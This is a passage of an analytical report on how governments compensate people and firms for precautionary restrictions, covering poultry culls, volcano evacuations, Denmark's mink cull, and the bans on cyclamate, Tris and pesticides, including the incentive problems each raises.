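Compensation can be too high even when it is below the price before an outbreak. In Cambodia, according to the guide, broilers sold for $1.04 before the outbreak, $0.39 during it and $1.30 afterwards. A government that paid 75 percent of the earlier price would have offered $0.78, which might have seemed low to farmers who remembered that price but was twice what they could get from a buyer during the outbreak. A farmer just outside the cull zone could then have doubled her money by getting her birds into it.

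High payments also lead to disputes over what was lost. Officials in An Giang, a Vietnamese province with many ducks, accused farmers of misstating the number and type of their birds. Hà Tây province could check claims against a census, and it published the claims so that neighbours could object. In Britain, the assessed values of animals tripled after foot-and-mouth disease broke out in 2001. Markets had closed, so officials had no current prices to use, and farmers had a say in choosing the valuers.

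A survey from Indonesia helps show why the exact percentage matters. *A Contingent Valuation Study on Indonesian Farmers' Willingness to Accept Compensation* (Yakhshilikov, Birol and colleagues, 2009) used 2007 interviews with nearly 2,700 households that kept village chickens in Yogyakarta. Interviewers asked how much the households would accept for each bird that officials culled. On average, they wanted about 30,000 rupiah for a healthy hen, 28,500 for a healthy-looking hen that might have had contact with a sick one, and 15,000 for a hen that looked sick.

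Suppose that 30,000 rupiah was also the market price before the outbreak, and that the government pays the same for every hen. A keeper who notices the first sick birds then has one or two hens worth less than the payment and many worth more. If she goes by the survey's average values, she will accept a cull only once enough of the flock looks sick:

| Payment as a share of market price | Share of hens that must look sick before she accepts |
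|---|---|
| 50 percent | all of them |
| 75 percent | 44 percent |
| 90 percent | 11 percent |
| 100 percent | none |

On these figures the rate affects *when* an owner reports, which matters a great deal with a disease that can kill a flock in days. But the delay would be shorter than the table shows if she realises that the healthy-looking hens will soon die too. The survey suggests that many keepers did not think that way, since they wanted almost as much for an exposed hen as for a safe one. Keepers who knew more about bird flu named similar sums, so better information might not have reduced what they wanted. The answers were hypothetical, nobody asked these households whether they would report a sick bird, and the study had not been peer reviewed.

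### What happened in each country

The country cases mostly come from the World Bank's guide and seminar and from the evaluators' review.

| Country | What the government offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | About $0.32 a bird at first, which provinces could top up if they had the money | Poor compliance with culls |
| Thailand | 100 percent of farm price in early 2004, then 75 percent | Some farmers reportedly moved infected birds into clean areas |
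| Nigeria | A flat rate at first, later rates by type and age | Farmers reported most outbreaks on commercial farms, and officials detected none from 2008 until the review |
| Laos | A rate high enough to encourage reports | No new cases in poultry from May 2010 until the review |
| Nepal | A low rate that inflation eroded further | Many farmers were reluctant to report, and outbreaks continued |
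| Indonesia | About $1 for a bird worth $2, with no consistent scheme | The disease became permanent |
| Egypt | Nothing | Almost no farmers reported, and the disease became permanent |

Some of the table's apparently strong support for paying rests on very little evidence. The claims that Thai farmers moved birds and Vietnamese farmers resisted culls appear in a 2007 letter to a medical journal by Kanamori and Jimba of the University of Tokyo, who took them from the World Bank. Neither claim comes with a count. The Vietnamese claim is also about whether farmers complied with culls, not whether they reported disease. Vietnam's agriculture ministry seems to have thought the compensation rate was too low, because its representative at the 2007 seminar recommended raising it to 75 percent.

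Mohammed Saidu, who worked on Nigeria's bird flu project, said at the seminar that a single price for every bird could lead owners to conceal disease if they thought it too low. Nepal had the same difficulty with ducks, which could be worth several times as much as chickens, so duck farmers preferred to sell their birds when the first ones died. Thailand avoided the problem with a price list that ran from $0.38 for a quail to $65 for an ostrich. Nigeria later adjusted its rates for type and age and published every payment in the newspapers. But it paid only registered farmers, which excluded anyone with fewer than 200 birds. Kanamori and Jimba write that the ministry at one point owed farmers more than $400,000 because it had run short of cash.

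The most striking contrast is between Nigeria and Egypt, and the evaluators took it as further evidence that compensation is critical. They may well be right, but the two countries differed in other ways. Most of Nigeria's birds lived on medium-sized and large commercial farms, where sick flocks are harder to hide. In Egypt, more than a tenth of poultry producers were small urban keepers, the kind the World Bank thought hardest to find. A government that can run an honest payment scheme is also likely to have better vets. Causation may also run partly the other way, because governments are less inclined to pay for culls once a disease has become permanent.

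Cases in which one country changed its policy are more persuasive, because the farmers, the vets and the disease stayed much the same while the payment changed. In Armenia, many farmers hid pigs that were sick with or had died of African swine fever until the government issued its compensation decree, several weeks into the epidemic. A North African country in the World Bank's guide first paid farms of every size, and small farmers sent in a burst of reports. When it restricted payment to large farms, the small farmers stopped reporting entirely and the main source of the virus went unchecked. Neither source gives numbers, and some of the small farmers may have stopped reporting because they had seen what a cull was like.

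Indonesia paid owners half the market price for culled birds, and this reportedly still produced a reasonable amount of culling where officials strictly controlled the movement of birds. This fits the compliance condition, in which a higher chance of being caught can make up for a lower payment.

Paying owners therefore probably increases reporting, particularly where inspection is weak, but nobody has measured by how much. The evaluators suggested that future projects record the proportion of outbreaks that farmers report themselves, the payment as a share of market value, and how long it takes to arrive. Comparing those figures before and after a change in the payment rate would be more informative than comparing Egypt and Nigeria again.

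### One payment with two jobs

Before her birds fall ill, a farmer decides how much to spend on *biosecurity*, measures that keep disease out, such as disinfecting boots and netting the sheds against wild birds. If they fall ill, she decides whether to report it. Officials cannot easily observe either decision. Compensation makes reporting more attractive, but it also reduces her loss from an outbreak and so weakens her incentive to prevent one, which is the moral hazard problem.

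Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*, use one mathematical model for a farmer's decisions about investing in biosecurity and reporting an infection. If the government covers every loss, an infected farm that reports is as well off as a healthy farm that spent nothing on biosecurity, and better off than a healthy farm that did spend. "It is not clear why anyone would biosecure", they remark. They therefore propose an indemnity that covers only part of the loss, so that farmers take care to prevent infection, and a fine for hiding an infection, so that they report it. The government would set the fine high enough that farmers are better off reporting, however bad the outbreak is.

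The economist Rob Fraser thought this conclusion too strong. In *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease* (2016), he argued that a single payment can encourage both biosecurity and reporting if the government sets the right amount. In his example, a healthy flock or herd is worth 100. Biosecurity costs 10 and cuts the chance of an outbreak from 45 to 25 percent. The farmer can secretly sell sick animals for 50, with a 10 percent chance of being caught.

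Without a fine, a farmer who cares only about her average income will report if the payment is above 50, because that is more than she would get from the quick sale. Biosecurity lowers her risk of an outbreak by 20 percentage points, so it is worth spending 10 on only if an outbreak would cost her more than 50. That requires a payment below 50, so no payment can make her both report and invest in biosecurity.

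Fraser assumes that a farmer who is caught pays a fine equal to the compensation. Hiding the disease is then worth 50 minus a tenth of the payment, and she will report for anything above about 45.5. This opens a gap:

| Situation | She reports if the payment is above | She takes care if the payment is below |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 50 | 50 |
| Fine equal to the payment | 45.5 | 50 |
| Fine equal to the payment, but sick animals sell for 60 | 54.5 | 50 |
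| Separate fine of 160, and sick animals sell for 60 | 44 | 50 |

Fraser's own calculations, which allow for farmers who dislike risk, give a similar result. A payment of 46 works, but at 43 farmers don't report and at 52 they don't take care. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because his single payment also sets the size of a penalty. Without that penalty, his example does not work. If sick animals fetch a better price, as in the third row, it works only with a separate fine.

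A fine of 160 is more than the whole flock is worth, and a small farmer might be unable to pay it. Better detection would help more, because if inspectors caught half of the owners who hid an infection, a fine of about 32 would have the same effect. A fine like the British Columbia ostrich farm's would also fall on owners who made honest mistakes.

Another way to encourage care is to pay less when officials find that a large share of the animals is infected, because a small outbreak suggests that the farmer was careful. Gramig and colleagues derive a rule of this kind but doubt that it suits very contagious diseases, such as bird flu. A careful farmer could lose her whole flock to one infected duck and be paid less, as if she had been careless.

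Simply abolishing compensation would not solve the problem either. Fraser describes a New Zealand model of cattle tuberculosis in which farmers without compensation did more to control the disease in their herds but tested less for it. They had more reason to prevent infection but also to avoid finding out about it, much as a worker without sick pay might avoid a COVID-19 test.

### Audits in the United States

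The United States has tried to make payment depend directly on the precautions farms take. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the federal agency that pays for culled poultry, had already set some requirements in *Conditions for Payment of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Indemnity Claims* (2018). In December 2024 it added a requirement that a commercial farm that has had bird flu pass a biosecurity audit before restocking to be eligible for another indemnity payment (APHIS 2024). According to WLJ's *USDA announces HPAI indemnity program* (2025), farms in the buffer zone around an outbreak also need an audit before they bring in birds, and farms that ignore the auditors' recommendations lose future payments during the same outbreak. The rule took effect on an interim basis, and APHIS (2025) reopened it for public comment until 14 April 2025.

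RRFN's *USDA tightens bird flu relief with new biosecurity rules* (2024) reports that $365 million of the $1.1 billion in federal indemnities had gone to 67 operations with more than one outbreak. That is a third of the total, or about $5.4 million per operation. Some of these farms may have been careless because they expected to be paid, which would be moral hazard. But a very large egg farm near a lake full of wild ducks could also be hit twice while doing everything right. The payment total does not show which farms were careless, whereas an audit at least examines what a farm has done.

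In the example, an audit removes the conflict between the two jobs, at least for careful farms. Suppose that sick animals sell for 60 and that the government pays 80 to farms that pass the audit and nothing to farms that fail. A careful farmer earns 85 on average after paying for biosecurity, while a careless farmer who quietly sells her sick animals earns 82 even if she is never fined. The high payment now rewards care and still makes the careful farmer report. But the careless farmer, whose farm is the most likely to have the disease, has even less reason to report than before, because she would get nothing for reporting sick animals and 60 for selling them.

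Under the American rule, the audit comes after an infection. A farmer can be paid for a first outbreak without having passed the new audit, so the rule gives her little extra reason to hide it. The audit matters later, when she wants to restock and be covered again. If she has failed an audit and then finds dead birds, she has much less reason to report them, and a government that cuts off her indemnity needs another way to learn about them.

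Insurance with premiums that rise with the risk would also encourage care, and Kaplow preferred it to free public compensation. *Negotiating security and resilience* reports that several companies insured British poultry producers against bird flu before 2021, but many left the market as outbreaks became more frequent, and the remaining policies became too expensive for most producers. A compulsory levy could still spread the cost, since farmers at low risk could not opt out. In its guide, the World Bank expected large commercial farms to move towards a mixture of levies and voluntary insurance, while public money continued to compensate small farmers and backyard keepers. Backyard keepers would be the hardest to collect a levy from, and officials are often least likely to find their sick birds.

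## Threats that may never arrive: evacuations, precautionary culls and bans

A laboratory test can usually show within days whether a keeper's poultry have flu. Other restrictions last for months while nobody knows whether the threat is real, and some end without anyone finding out. Volcanoes are the simplest case, because the decisions of the people living below don't affect whether a volcano erupts.

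### Evacuations that outlast people's savings

La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, exploded unexpectedly on 8 July 1976. Bulletins from the time, collected in IPGP's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption*, describe a new crack about 300 metres long that emitted steam, gas and ash but no molten rock. Some scientists feared a much worse eruption, while others expected only steam explosions. On 15 August the authorities ordered 73,600 people to leave, according to Volcano Atlas' *Soufrière Guadeloupe*. The feared eruption never came, and the activity had ended by March 1977. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest*, which examines the case, says officials must weigh the social and economic losses from false alarms as well as the potential damage from an eruption.

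About 25,000 people fled on the day of the first explosion, before anyone ordered them to, so they didn't need payment to leave. Keeping people away is harder, because the danger seems smaller with each quiet day while the cost of staying away keeps growing.

In October 1999, Ecuador's government ordered more than 25,000 people away from the volcano Tungurahua. About 17,000 of them lived in Baños, a tourist town at the foot of the volcano. The town and the surrounding villages emptied in 36 hours, according to *Saving Lives, Destroying Livelihoods*. Families sold their livestock for a fraction of its worth and turned their chickens and goats loose, without knowing whether they would be gone for a week or six months.

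People evacuated from around Ecuador's Tungurahua volcano got little help, because the country was in an economic and political crisis. After four months, ReliefWeb's *Update Ecuador/Tungurahua volcano menace* described the government's response as inadequate and said the situation could last two years. Deseret News' *Ecuador volcano disrupting lives as rumbles force towns to clear* (1999) quoted a hotel owner, Guillermo Herrera, who had lived on his savings until they ran out.

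Hundreds of people soon slipped back into the closed area to feed their animals and plant corn and potatoes, according to the Associated Press (2000). In November hundreds pushed past a military checkpoint, and police used tear gas to force them back. After violent clashes with soldiers in early January, about 3,000 residents went home under an agreement with the provincial governor (BBC News, *Residents return to volcano town*, 2000).

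The evacuation order was still in force when residents returned. *Volcanic Hazard or Economic Destitution*, by Lane, Tobin and Whiteford, says that community leaders organised the return because people had no other way to make a living. In her thesis, Lane found that those who went back considered the volcano far less threatening than destitution. Politicians and tourist businesses had also run a publicity campaign that played down the danger, and some residents may have believed that their faith would protect them. The lack of income probably made it harder to stay away and also gave the town's businesses a reason to persuade everyone that the risk was small.

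Baños recovered, but Lane and her co-authors think residents and tourists became less aware of the hazard. The volcano did eventually bury a nearby settlement, as Primicias' *Juive Grande se levanta de las cenizas tras ser sepultada* reports.

A household needs support for as long as a restriction lasts. Nobody in Baños knew how long that would be, so the size of any single payment would have been a guess. Weekly support until people may go home requires no forecast, but the government has to accept an unknown total cost.

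### Buying the cattle

Merapi, a volcano in Indonesia, erupted repeatedly in October and November 2010, killing around 275 people and forcing 287,131 to evacuate, according to *Livestock Recovery Programme on Merapi Disruption Area*. *Lessons learned from the 2010 evacuations at Merapi volcano* analysed 1,969 questionnaires and found that between 50 and 70 percent of evacuees had gone back into the danger zone during the crisis. Their trust in the government and its volcanologists was very high, so distrust is unlikely to be the main reason they returned, although the survey measured trust after the eruption had proved the warnings right.

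After a volcano erupted in Indonesia, many evacuees worried about their cattle. Manto Suyatno, who kept eight cows seven kilometres from the summit, refused to move them to a shelter. He said guards at the checkpoint let him through to see them (TerraDaily, *Livestock taken to safety after Indonesia's volcano eruption*). ReliefWeb reports that some people died when they went back to care for their animals.

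The government tried to remove this reason for returning by offering to buy the animals. It set aside about 100 billion rupiah for the purchases and feed. UGM's *72,047 livestocks have not been evacuated from Merapi*, a university report, lists prices of 10 million rupiah for a dairy cow in milk, 7 million for one that had not yet calved and 5 million for a calf. The prices were meant to match the market, and officials warned farmers that private traders might offer less. One woman in the TerraDaily report had sold her cows for 7.5 million each when the normal price was 10 million.

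When the university published its figures, owners had sold 292 animals and planned to sell another 3,807. At 7 million rupiah each, the whole fund could have bought about 14,000 animals, a fifth of those still on the mountain. Too few owners had sold to show whether buying their cattle keeps them off the mountain.

UGM's *Rp25.5 billion prepared, Merapi dead cattle reimbursement fund disbursed soon* reported that in December the government took 25.5 billion rupiah from the fund to pay for 3,000 cattle that had already died. That comes to 8.5 million rupiah each. The money helped the owners but came too late to stop anyone from going back. A promise in October to pay for any animal that died in the closed area might have stopped people from returning, and it would have cost nothing for the animals that survived. Some owners would still have gone back to feed hungry animals, and the promise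 might have led others to leave behind animals they could have moved. In 2022 the head of Indonesia's disaster agency was still saying that farmers' reluctance to leave their livestock hampered evacuations, according to Tempo's *Livestock Evacuation Saves Humans from Impacts of Volcanic Disasters*.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next order

Officials often worry that people who have obeyed one unnecessary order will ignore the next. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for this effect on the Carolina coast, where two hurricanes led to evacuation orders in the summer of 1996. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), they found that an unnecessary first evacuation had little influence on what people did the second time.

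Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compares American areas with different rates of false tornado warnings. Tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference.

False alarms seemed to matter more for tornadoes, which is surprising because taking shelter for half an hour is far less disruptive than leaving home for days. This may be because people in tornado country hear false warnings repeatedly, whereas the Carolina study covered a single season. If so, people will tolerate false alarms unless they are frequent.

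Neither study tested whether compensating people for a false alarm makes them more willing to obey the next order. Compensation could matter even for people who still trust the warnings. Herrera had spent his savings on the first evacuation, so he would have had nothing to live on during a second, however much he believed the volcanologists.

### Denmark's mink

Denmark's mink cull shows how a precaution against an uncertain threat can become a permanent closure. Denmark found its first infected mink farm in June 2020. Hansen's *Det danske minkerhverv* describes how the government kept changing its strategy. The government killed the mink on the first three infected farms as a precaution, decided in July that this was unnecessary, and in October began killing infected herds and all herds within 7.8 km of them.

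On 2 November the state's infectious disease institute, Statens Serum Institut, told officials about Cluster 5, a mutated virus from mink. Preliminary laboratory tests suggested that antibodies worked less well against it, so future vaccines might be less effective against it too. Two days later the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that all the country's mink, about 15 million animals, had to be killed.

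The government had no legal power to do this. Minkkommissionen, the commission that investigated the cull for parliament, found that the law covered infected herds and those inside the zones, but not healthy herds elsewhere. Ministers had also promised farmers, without legal authority, a bonus of 20 kroner per mink for emptying their farms within ten days, or five days for smaller herds. The commission called the announcement grossly misleading and found it understandable that farmers took it for an order, partly because the authorities probably couldn't have finished the cull in a reasonable time without the farmers' help.

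The authorities themselves killed no healthy mink outside the zones, according to Miljø- og Fødevareministeriet's *Redegørelse for forløbet vedrørende manglende hjemmel* (2020), and left that to the farmers. This does not prove that the bonus persuaded anyone, because any of three other reasons could have been enough: farmers had just heard that their animals endangered the world's vaccines, they believed officials would come and kill the mink if they didn't, and they expected compensation for their losses.

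In September 2020, Danish officials estimated that compensation for killing every mink herd would cost 3 billion kroner if done before the pelting season or 1.1 billion if done after it, excluding buildings and equipment. When parties in parliament reached an agreement in January 2021, they put the total at 15.6 to 18.8 billion. The latest estimate is 29.1 billion, according to B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026).

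A large part of that money compensates for the loss of the industry's future business. The government had killed the breeding animals too, which made it very hard for farmers to start again. It therefore agreed to pay them for nine years of lost earnings, from 2022 to 2030, and for the value their sheds and cages would have had at the end of that period. It also compensated feed suppliers, auction houses and other businesses that depended on the farms.

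Sparing the breeding animals might have avoided much of this. Kåre Mølbak, the institute's scientific director, said later that he could have imagined killing 99.5 percent of the mink and keeping the important breeding stock. Nobody had asked his institute whether that would be safe. A group of veterinary advisers thought it would be possible to keep enough animals safely.

The government offered to cover farmers' costs if they wanted to wait and start again, but it would not pay for their buildings. The fur breeders' association advised its members to refuse because the businesses they all relied on would be gone. Nearly everyone chose permanent closure, which also paid better. The ministry had budgeted 120 million kroner for the restart scheme, but by January 2024 it expected to spend about 3 million (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, 2024).

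The settlement looks generous even for a closure. Early in the negotiations, the business ministry roughly estimated that farmers might win 4 to 5 billion kroner in court for closing down, plus 1.8 to 2.8 billion for animals killed but not pelted in 2020, as Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2025) confirmed to parliament. The closure payments to farmers alone should now reach about 13.3 billion, according to another answer from Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2025). The government was probably in a weak position to bargain because it had acted without legal authority.

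The Local's *Danish mink fur breeders received too much compensation* (2024) describes a report suggesting that mink farmers could receive an average of 8 million kroner more than they would have earned by selling the skins. The whole scheme might then cost 50 percent more than it should. The ministry attributed part of the increase to farmers' production costs, which were lower than it had assumed, so their lost profits were higher.

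Even so, many farmers have waited years for their money. The last claims should be settled in the third quarter of 2028, almost eight years after the cull. The European Commission has refused to extend its approval of the state aid beyond 1 April 2027, and contractors have demolished only 332 of about 1,400 farms, as B.T.'s *EU-nej til forlænget statsstøtte forsinker minkerstatninger* (2026) reported. Some politicians who had supported the compensation turned against it as the cost grew, according to Courthouse News.

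In November 2026, the government dropped another promise, made by Frederiksen's earlier government, to seek an EU exemption for Danish mink farming. More than 200 farmers do not know what compensation they might get, according to *DD-beskyldning om tillidsbrud i regeringens kovending i minksagen* (Wolfenberg, 2026). This is the commitment problem again, because the farmers have already killed their mink and can no longer use them to bargain.

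### China's wildlife farms

On 24 February 2020, while officials suspected that COVID-19 had reached people through a market selling wild animals, China's national legislature banned eating wild land animals, including farmed ones. It told local governments to help affected farmers find other work and to give them some compensation, depending on circumstances.

In May, Hunan province offered 120 yuan a kilogram for cobras and rat snakes, 75 yuan a kilogram for bamboo rats and 600 yuan for a civet. Neighbouring Jiangxi also announced a scheme. But by then farmers had spent almost three months feeding animals that nobody could legally sell for food, and those in slower provinces had to wait longer. A price per kilogram also leaves out any money a farmer still owes on her cages. Local officials had encouraged many of these farmers to enter the business as a way out of poverty, so it is hard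 to argue that the farmers should have expected the ban.

The ban also allowed people to continue raising certain species for fur, medicine or research, so a farmer might keep her animals and sell them for another purpose. This saved the government money, but some contact between people and wild animals continued.

### Paying only if the threat proves unfounded

The Danish and Chinese schemes paid people without waiting to find out how dangerous their animals had been. A contract can instead make payment depend on how serious the danger turns out to be, which may be cheaper when the two sides disagree about the risk.

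Suppose a restriction costs a firm 100. The firm thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the threat is real, while the regulator thinks the chance is 40 percent. The regulator could pay the firm 100 whatever happens, or promise it 110 if the threat proves unfounded and nothing if it proves real.

| | Firm receives if the threat is real | Firm receives if it is unfounded | Average value, by the firm's odds | Average cost, by the regulator's odds |
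|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payment that depends on the outcome | 0 | 110 | 104.5 | 66 |

The contract is in effect a bet, because the firm and the regulator disagree about how likely payment is. The firm is 95 percent sure it will collect the 110, so it values the promise at 104.5, more than the restriction costs. The regulator thinks the chance of having to pay is only 60 percent, so it expects to pay 66 on average and save 34.

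The firm and the regulator can't both be right about the odds, though. If the firm is right, taxpayers will pay 104.5 on average, slightly more than they would with the flat payment. If the regulator is right, the firm will get 66 on average for a loss of 100. The contract also works only if the firm thinks the threat is less likely than the regulator does. If the firm put the threat at 40 percent and the regulator at 5, the firm would want a promise of about 167, which the regulator would expect to cost it 158.

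Doubt about a threat normally weakens a firm's reason to comply. Where the contract works, it offsets at least part of that effect, because a firm that doubts the threat values the promised payment more. Offering a choice between the two payments could also reveal what the firm believes. A firm that cares only about its average income will prefer the 110 if it puts the probability of the threat below about 9 percent. A firm that publicly calls the danger imaginary but asks for the flat 100 is probably less sure than it claims, or it needs the money now.

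The contract compensates people who were restricted because of a threat that never arrived, and they have the strongest complaint about fairness. But it pays nothing to a farmer who loses a healthy flock to stop a real epidemic, even though her loss protected her neighbours. It also doesn't help anyone who needs money immediately. Herrera could not have paid for food in December with a promise that depended on what the volcano did over the next two years.

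### When nobody can tell whether the precaution was necessary

Someone also has to decide whether the threat was unfounded. At La Soufrière this would have been fairly easy, because the evacuation had no effect on the volcano. The parties could have agreed that payment would be due if no major eruption occurred by a certain date.

Denmark's mink cull may have destroyed the evidence that would have shown whether it was needed. Statens Serum Institut had warned that if mink farming continued as normal in 2021, the virus could spread through a large population of mink and mutate again. Hansen says the fear about vaccines was apparently unfounded, but that it is hard to describe, let alone document, what would have happened with a smaller closure or none. Under an outcome-dependent contract, the government could have claimed that the cull had prevented a disaster, and the farmers could have disputed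 that there was any disaster to prevent.

China's farmers might have waited even longer for an answer, because more than six years after the ban, scientists still dispute how COVID-19 first reached people.

A contract can avoid some of these disputes by naming a narrower test for payment. Denmark could have promised to pay if independent laboratories found, within six months, that antibodies worked normally against Cluster 5. Killing the mink would not have interfered with that test, because the laboratories already had samples. But the test would not have shown whether millions of infected mink could produce new variants later, which was the institute's other worry. The firm could therefore be paid even if that wider danger was real.

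Both sides would then have a financial interest in whether the threat is judged real. The regulator would save 110 if it were, so an independent panel should decide. A company that found signs of danger in its own records would lose 110 by disclosing them. This is a serious flaw if the regulator depends on the company for information, and a panel would help less in that case. The contract could cancel the payment and impose a fine if the company hid evidence, but that works only if the company is likely to be caught.

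### Assurance bonds

Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings (1990) proposed instead that a company be required to deposit money, as an *environmental assurance bond*, before doing something with uncertain environmental effects. The deposit would equal the largest damage the company might plausibly cause, on current evidence, and would earn interest. The company would get back some or all of it when it could show that the damage did not happen or could not be as bad as feared. If there was damage, the authority would use the deposit to repair it or compensate the people harmed.

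Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company must deposit 1,000 to cover the worst case. It earns 3 percent a year on the deposit but could earn 8 percent elsewhere, so the uncertainty costs it 50 a year. If it pays 120 for research that lowers the worst case to 200, it will save 40 a year and recover the cost in three years. The company therefore has a reason to investigate the danger, though it would still rather hide a bad result than report it.

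Under the outcome-dependent contract, the public pays a company to stop and bears the cost if the fear was mistaken. The bond instead lets the company go ahead but makes it bear the cost of the uncertainty until it can produce evidence. The bond suits cases where someone profits from creating a risk, and it fits the strong version of the precautionary principle.

However, a deposit protects the public only if money can repair the damage and the company can afford the full sum. No company could pay for an outbreak that killed millions, or for the worst outcomes that some people fear from advanced AI. A smaller deposit would leave the public to bear most of the loss, so a ban might be the only adequate precaution. Even a moderate deposit could shut out a small firm while a richer competitor continued the same activity. Requiring a deposit from the people of Baños would make no sense, because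 they had run out of money and had not created the danger.

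## When companies bear the cost: banned products and removed equipment

Findings about households under quarantine may not carry over to companies, which have more options. A household can obey the order or break it, and it may run out of money within weeks, while a company can borrow, raise its prices, sell something else, lobby against the rule or challenge it in court. Companies also differ greatly in how large a loss they can survive. Coca-Cola can absorb a loss that would close a family firm that sews children's pyjamas.

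### A sweetener and its warnings

During the 1960s American food companies put cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, in diet drinks, canned fruit and children's vitamins. In October 1969 researchers at Abbott Laboratories, the largest producer of cyclamate, found that the sweetener had given rats bladder cancer. Abbott told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which immediately banned cyclamate from food because the law prohibited any additive that caused cancer in animals. Shops had several months to sell their remaining stock. Abbott's cyclamate sales were $13 million in the year before the ban, according to Washington Monthly's *Picking Up the Tab* (1972), a hostile account of the industry's later campaign for compensation.

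Abbott reported evidence that got its own product banned, although nobody had promised to compensate it. It probably had little to gain by staying silent. Two FDA scientists had already found chromosome damage and birth defects in animal tests, so somebody else might well have found the cancer, and hiding the evidence could have exposed Abbott to ruinous lawsuits. Abbott was under much more scrutiny than a poultry keeper with a few dead birds.

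The government first estimated the industry's losses at $250 million to $500 million. Within weeks, Coca-Cola and Pepsi were selling diet drinks without cyclamate, because they had developed them a year earlier. A Coca-Cola representative called this "taking out insurance". Campbell, the soup company, had never used cyclamate. But a fruit growers' cooperative, California Canners and Growers, had just finished canning its whole year's harvest in cyclamate syrup. It was left with 3.2 million cases of fruit and a loss of up to $15 million.

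The growers asked Congress for help, which led to a bill that would have let growers, manufacturers and distributors sue the federal government for their losses. Its supporters put the total at $100 million to $120 million, including $34 million for soft-drink companies. Washington Monthly objected that payments would rise with business losses rather than with need. The big companies stayed in the background while congressmen talked about a peach farmer who had lost $3,000. Large companies can organise a campaign more easily than small ones, as Olson's theory predicts, but here they needed the small ones to win sympathy.

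Supporters of the bill also argued that companies had reason to trust cyclamate because the FDA had listed it as "generally recognized as safe". But *Advising or Legitimizing* (2019) recounts that a scientific advisory board had opposed its uncontrolled use as early as 1954, because nobody knew what eating large amounts for years would do. When rumours spread in early 1969 that the FDA would take cyclamate off the list, soft-drink companies sent telegrams asking it to wait, and Dole Pineapple wanted a year's delay. Companies that lobbied the FDA not to change the list can't easily claim that they relied on it.

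The House passed the bill by 177 to 170 in July 1972, according to the *1972 Scorecard Vote* from LCV, an environmental campaign group. Senators held hearings, but the bill never became law. In the mid-1980s, reviews by FDA scientists and the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence did not show that cyclamate by itself causes cancer. The United States still bans cyclamate, though the European Union allows it. A contract that paid if the threat proved unfounded might have compensated the growers, but only about fifteen years after they lost their harvest.

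### Sleepwear treated to meet a federal rule

In the early 1970s the federal government set strict flammability standards for children's sleepwear, and textile companies treated much of their fabric with a flame retardant called Tris. In February 1977 the National Cancer Institute published preliminary results showing that Tris caused cancer in rats and mice. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned Tris-treated sleepwear that April, after the industry had stopped making it.

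These companies had a better claim to compensation than the soft-drink makers, because they had used the chemical to obey another federal rule. It is less clear how far the government had forced them to use it. A federal judge found that Tris was the only retardant that worked on polyester and two similar fabrics, so the standard had in practice required it. But the commission's announcement, *TRIS-Treated Children's Garments Ban*, noted that the standard named no chemical and that some fabrics resist fire without treatment.

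The ban put most of the loss on the companies that sewed the garments. Shops had to refund customers who returned unwashed clothes, and garment makers had to refund the shops, but the act gave garment makers no right to a refund from the mills that had sold them the treated fabric. Some garment makers had not known what Tris was. According to testimony in Reagan Library's *TRIS (Chemical Flame Retardant)*, a file of White House papers, more than 70 percent of clothing manufacturers were small businesses, and one congressman knew of at least three that had closed because of the ban.

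A large textile company, Springs Mills, sued instead. In June 1977 it won a ruling that the ban was void because the commission had skipped the required hearings. The commission then had to pursue sellers one at a time. The ruling did not help the garment makers much, because shops still insisted on returning the clothes to them.

Congress passed a compensation bill in 1978, but President Jimmy Carter refused to sign it. He argued in a message printed in the Congressional Record (1978) that the government might have to pay an industry whenever a product used to meet a standard turned out to be dangerous. The bill could also have rewarded companies that kept selling Tris-treated clothes after the first evidence of a cancer risk in 1975. The Justice Department thought the only close precedent was the U.S. Court of Claims case *Mizokami v. United States* (1969), which concerned spinach, and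 that compensation under it would require the government to have done something wrong.

The long argument over compensation seems to have delayed the disposal of dangerous clothes. In 1978, 76 companies told the commission that they held about nine million Tris-treated garments. Three years later they had turned about 3.9 million into industrial rags or otherwise destroyed them, but almost five million remained in storage, and some had recently gone on sale. The commission's acting chairman wrote that companies were apparently reluctant to destroy their stock while Congress might still compensate those who held it.

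Congress' *Public Law 97-395* (1982) let companies claim compensation in court for losses from the ban on Tris. It passed in December 1982, more than five and a half years after the ban, when some companies had already closed. It covered production costs but not lost profits. Companies had to prove that they had disposed of their stock lawfully, and those that had exported it after June 1978 got nothing. The court also had to consider whether a company had acted in good faith and whether it could reasonably have tested Tris for long-term dangers.

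The Tris companies got their law, which the cyclamate companies had failed to do. The conflict between two federal rules gave them a stronger case, but they also had powerful supporters. Carroll Campbell, the congressman who sponsored the bill in the House, warned the White House budget director about the textile industry's influence in Congress. He said half of each chamber could be expected to support the industry on trade. These two cases don't show how much of the Tris companies' success was due to their stronger case rather than their stronger lobby.

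### When the regulator has to pay

In 1972, the year the cyclamate bill stalled, Congress gave pesticide owners the kind of protection it had refused food companies. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended or cancelled a pesticide, the agency had to reimburse people who held stocks of it, up to its cost. The agency also had to accept some of these products and dispose of them at public expense, according to EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988*. A manufacturer lost its claim if it knew of facts that made the pesticide unacceptable and kept producing it without telling the agency. That condition gave companies a reason to disclose bad results, if they thought someone might later find out what they had known.

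LCV complained that such payments would discourage regulators from acting and make untested products profitable. The second complaint is the investment problem that Kaplow described, but the first is about the agency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmers and dealers hold a pesticide worth 40 million, and that destroying it safely would cost 20 million. A ban would prevent 150 million in harm, so it is clearly worthwhile. But compensation and disposal would take the entire 60 million annual budget of the agency's pesticide office, so officials might order another study instead, or let farmers use up their stocks.

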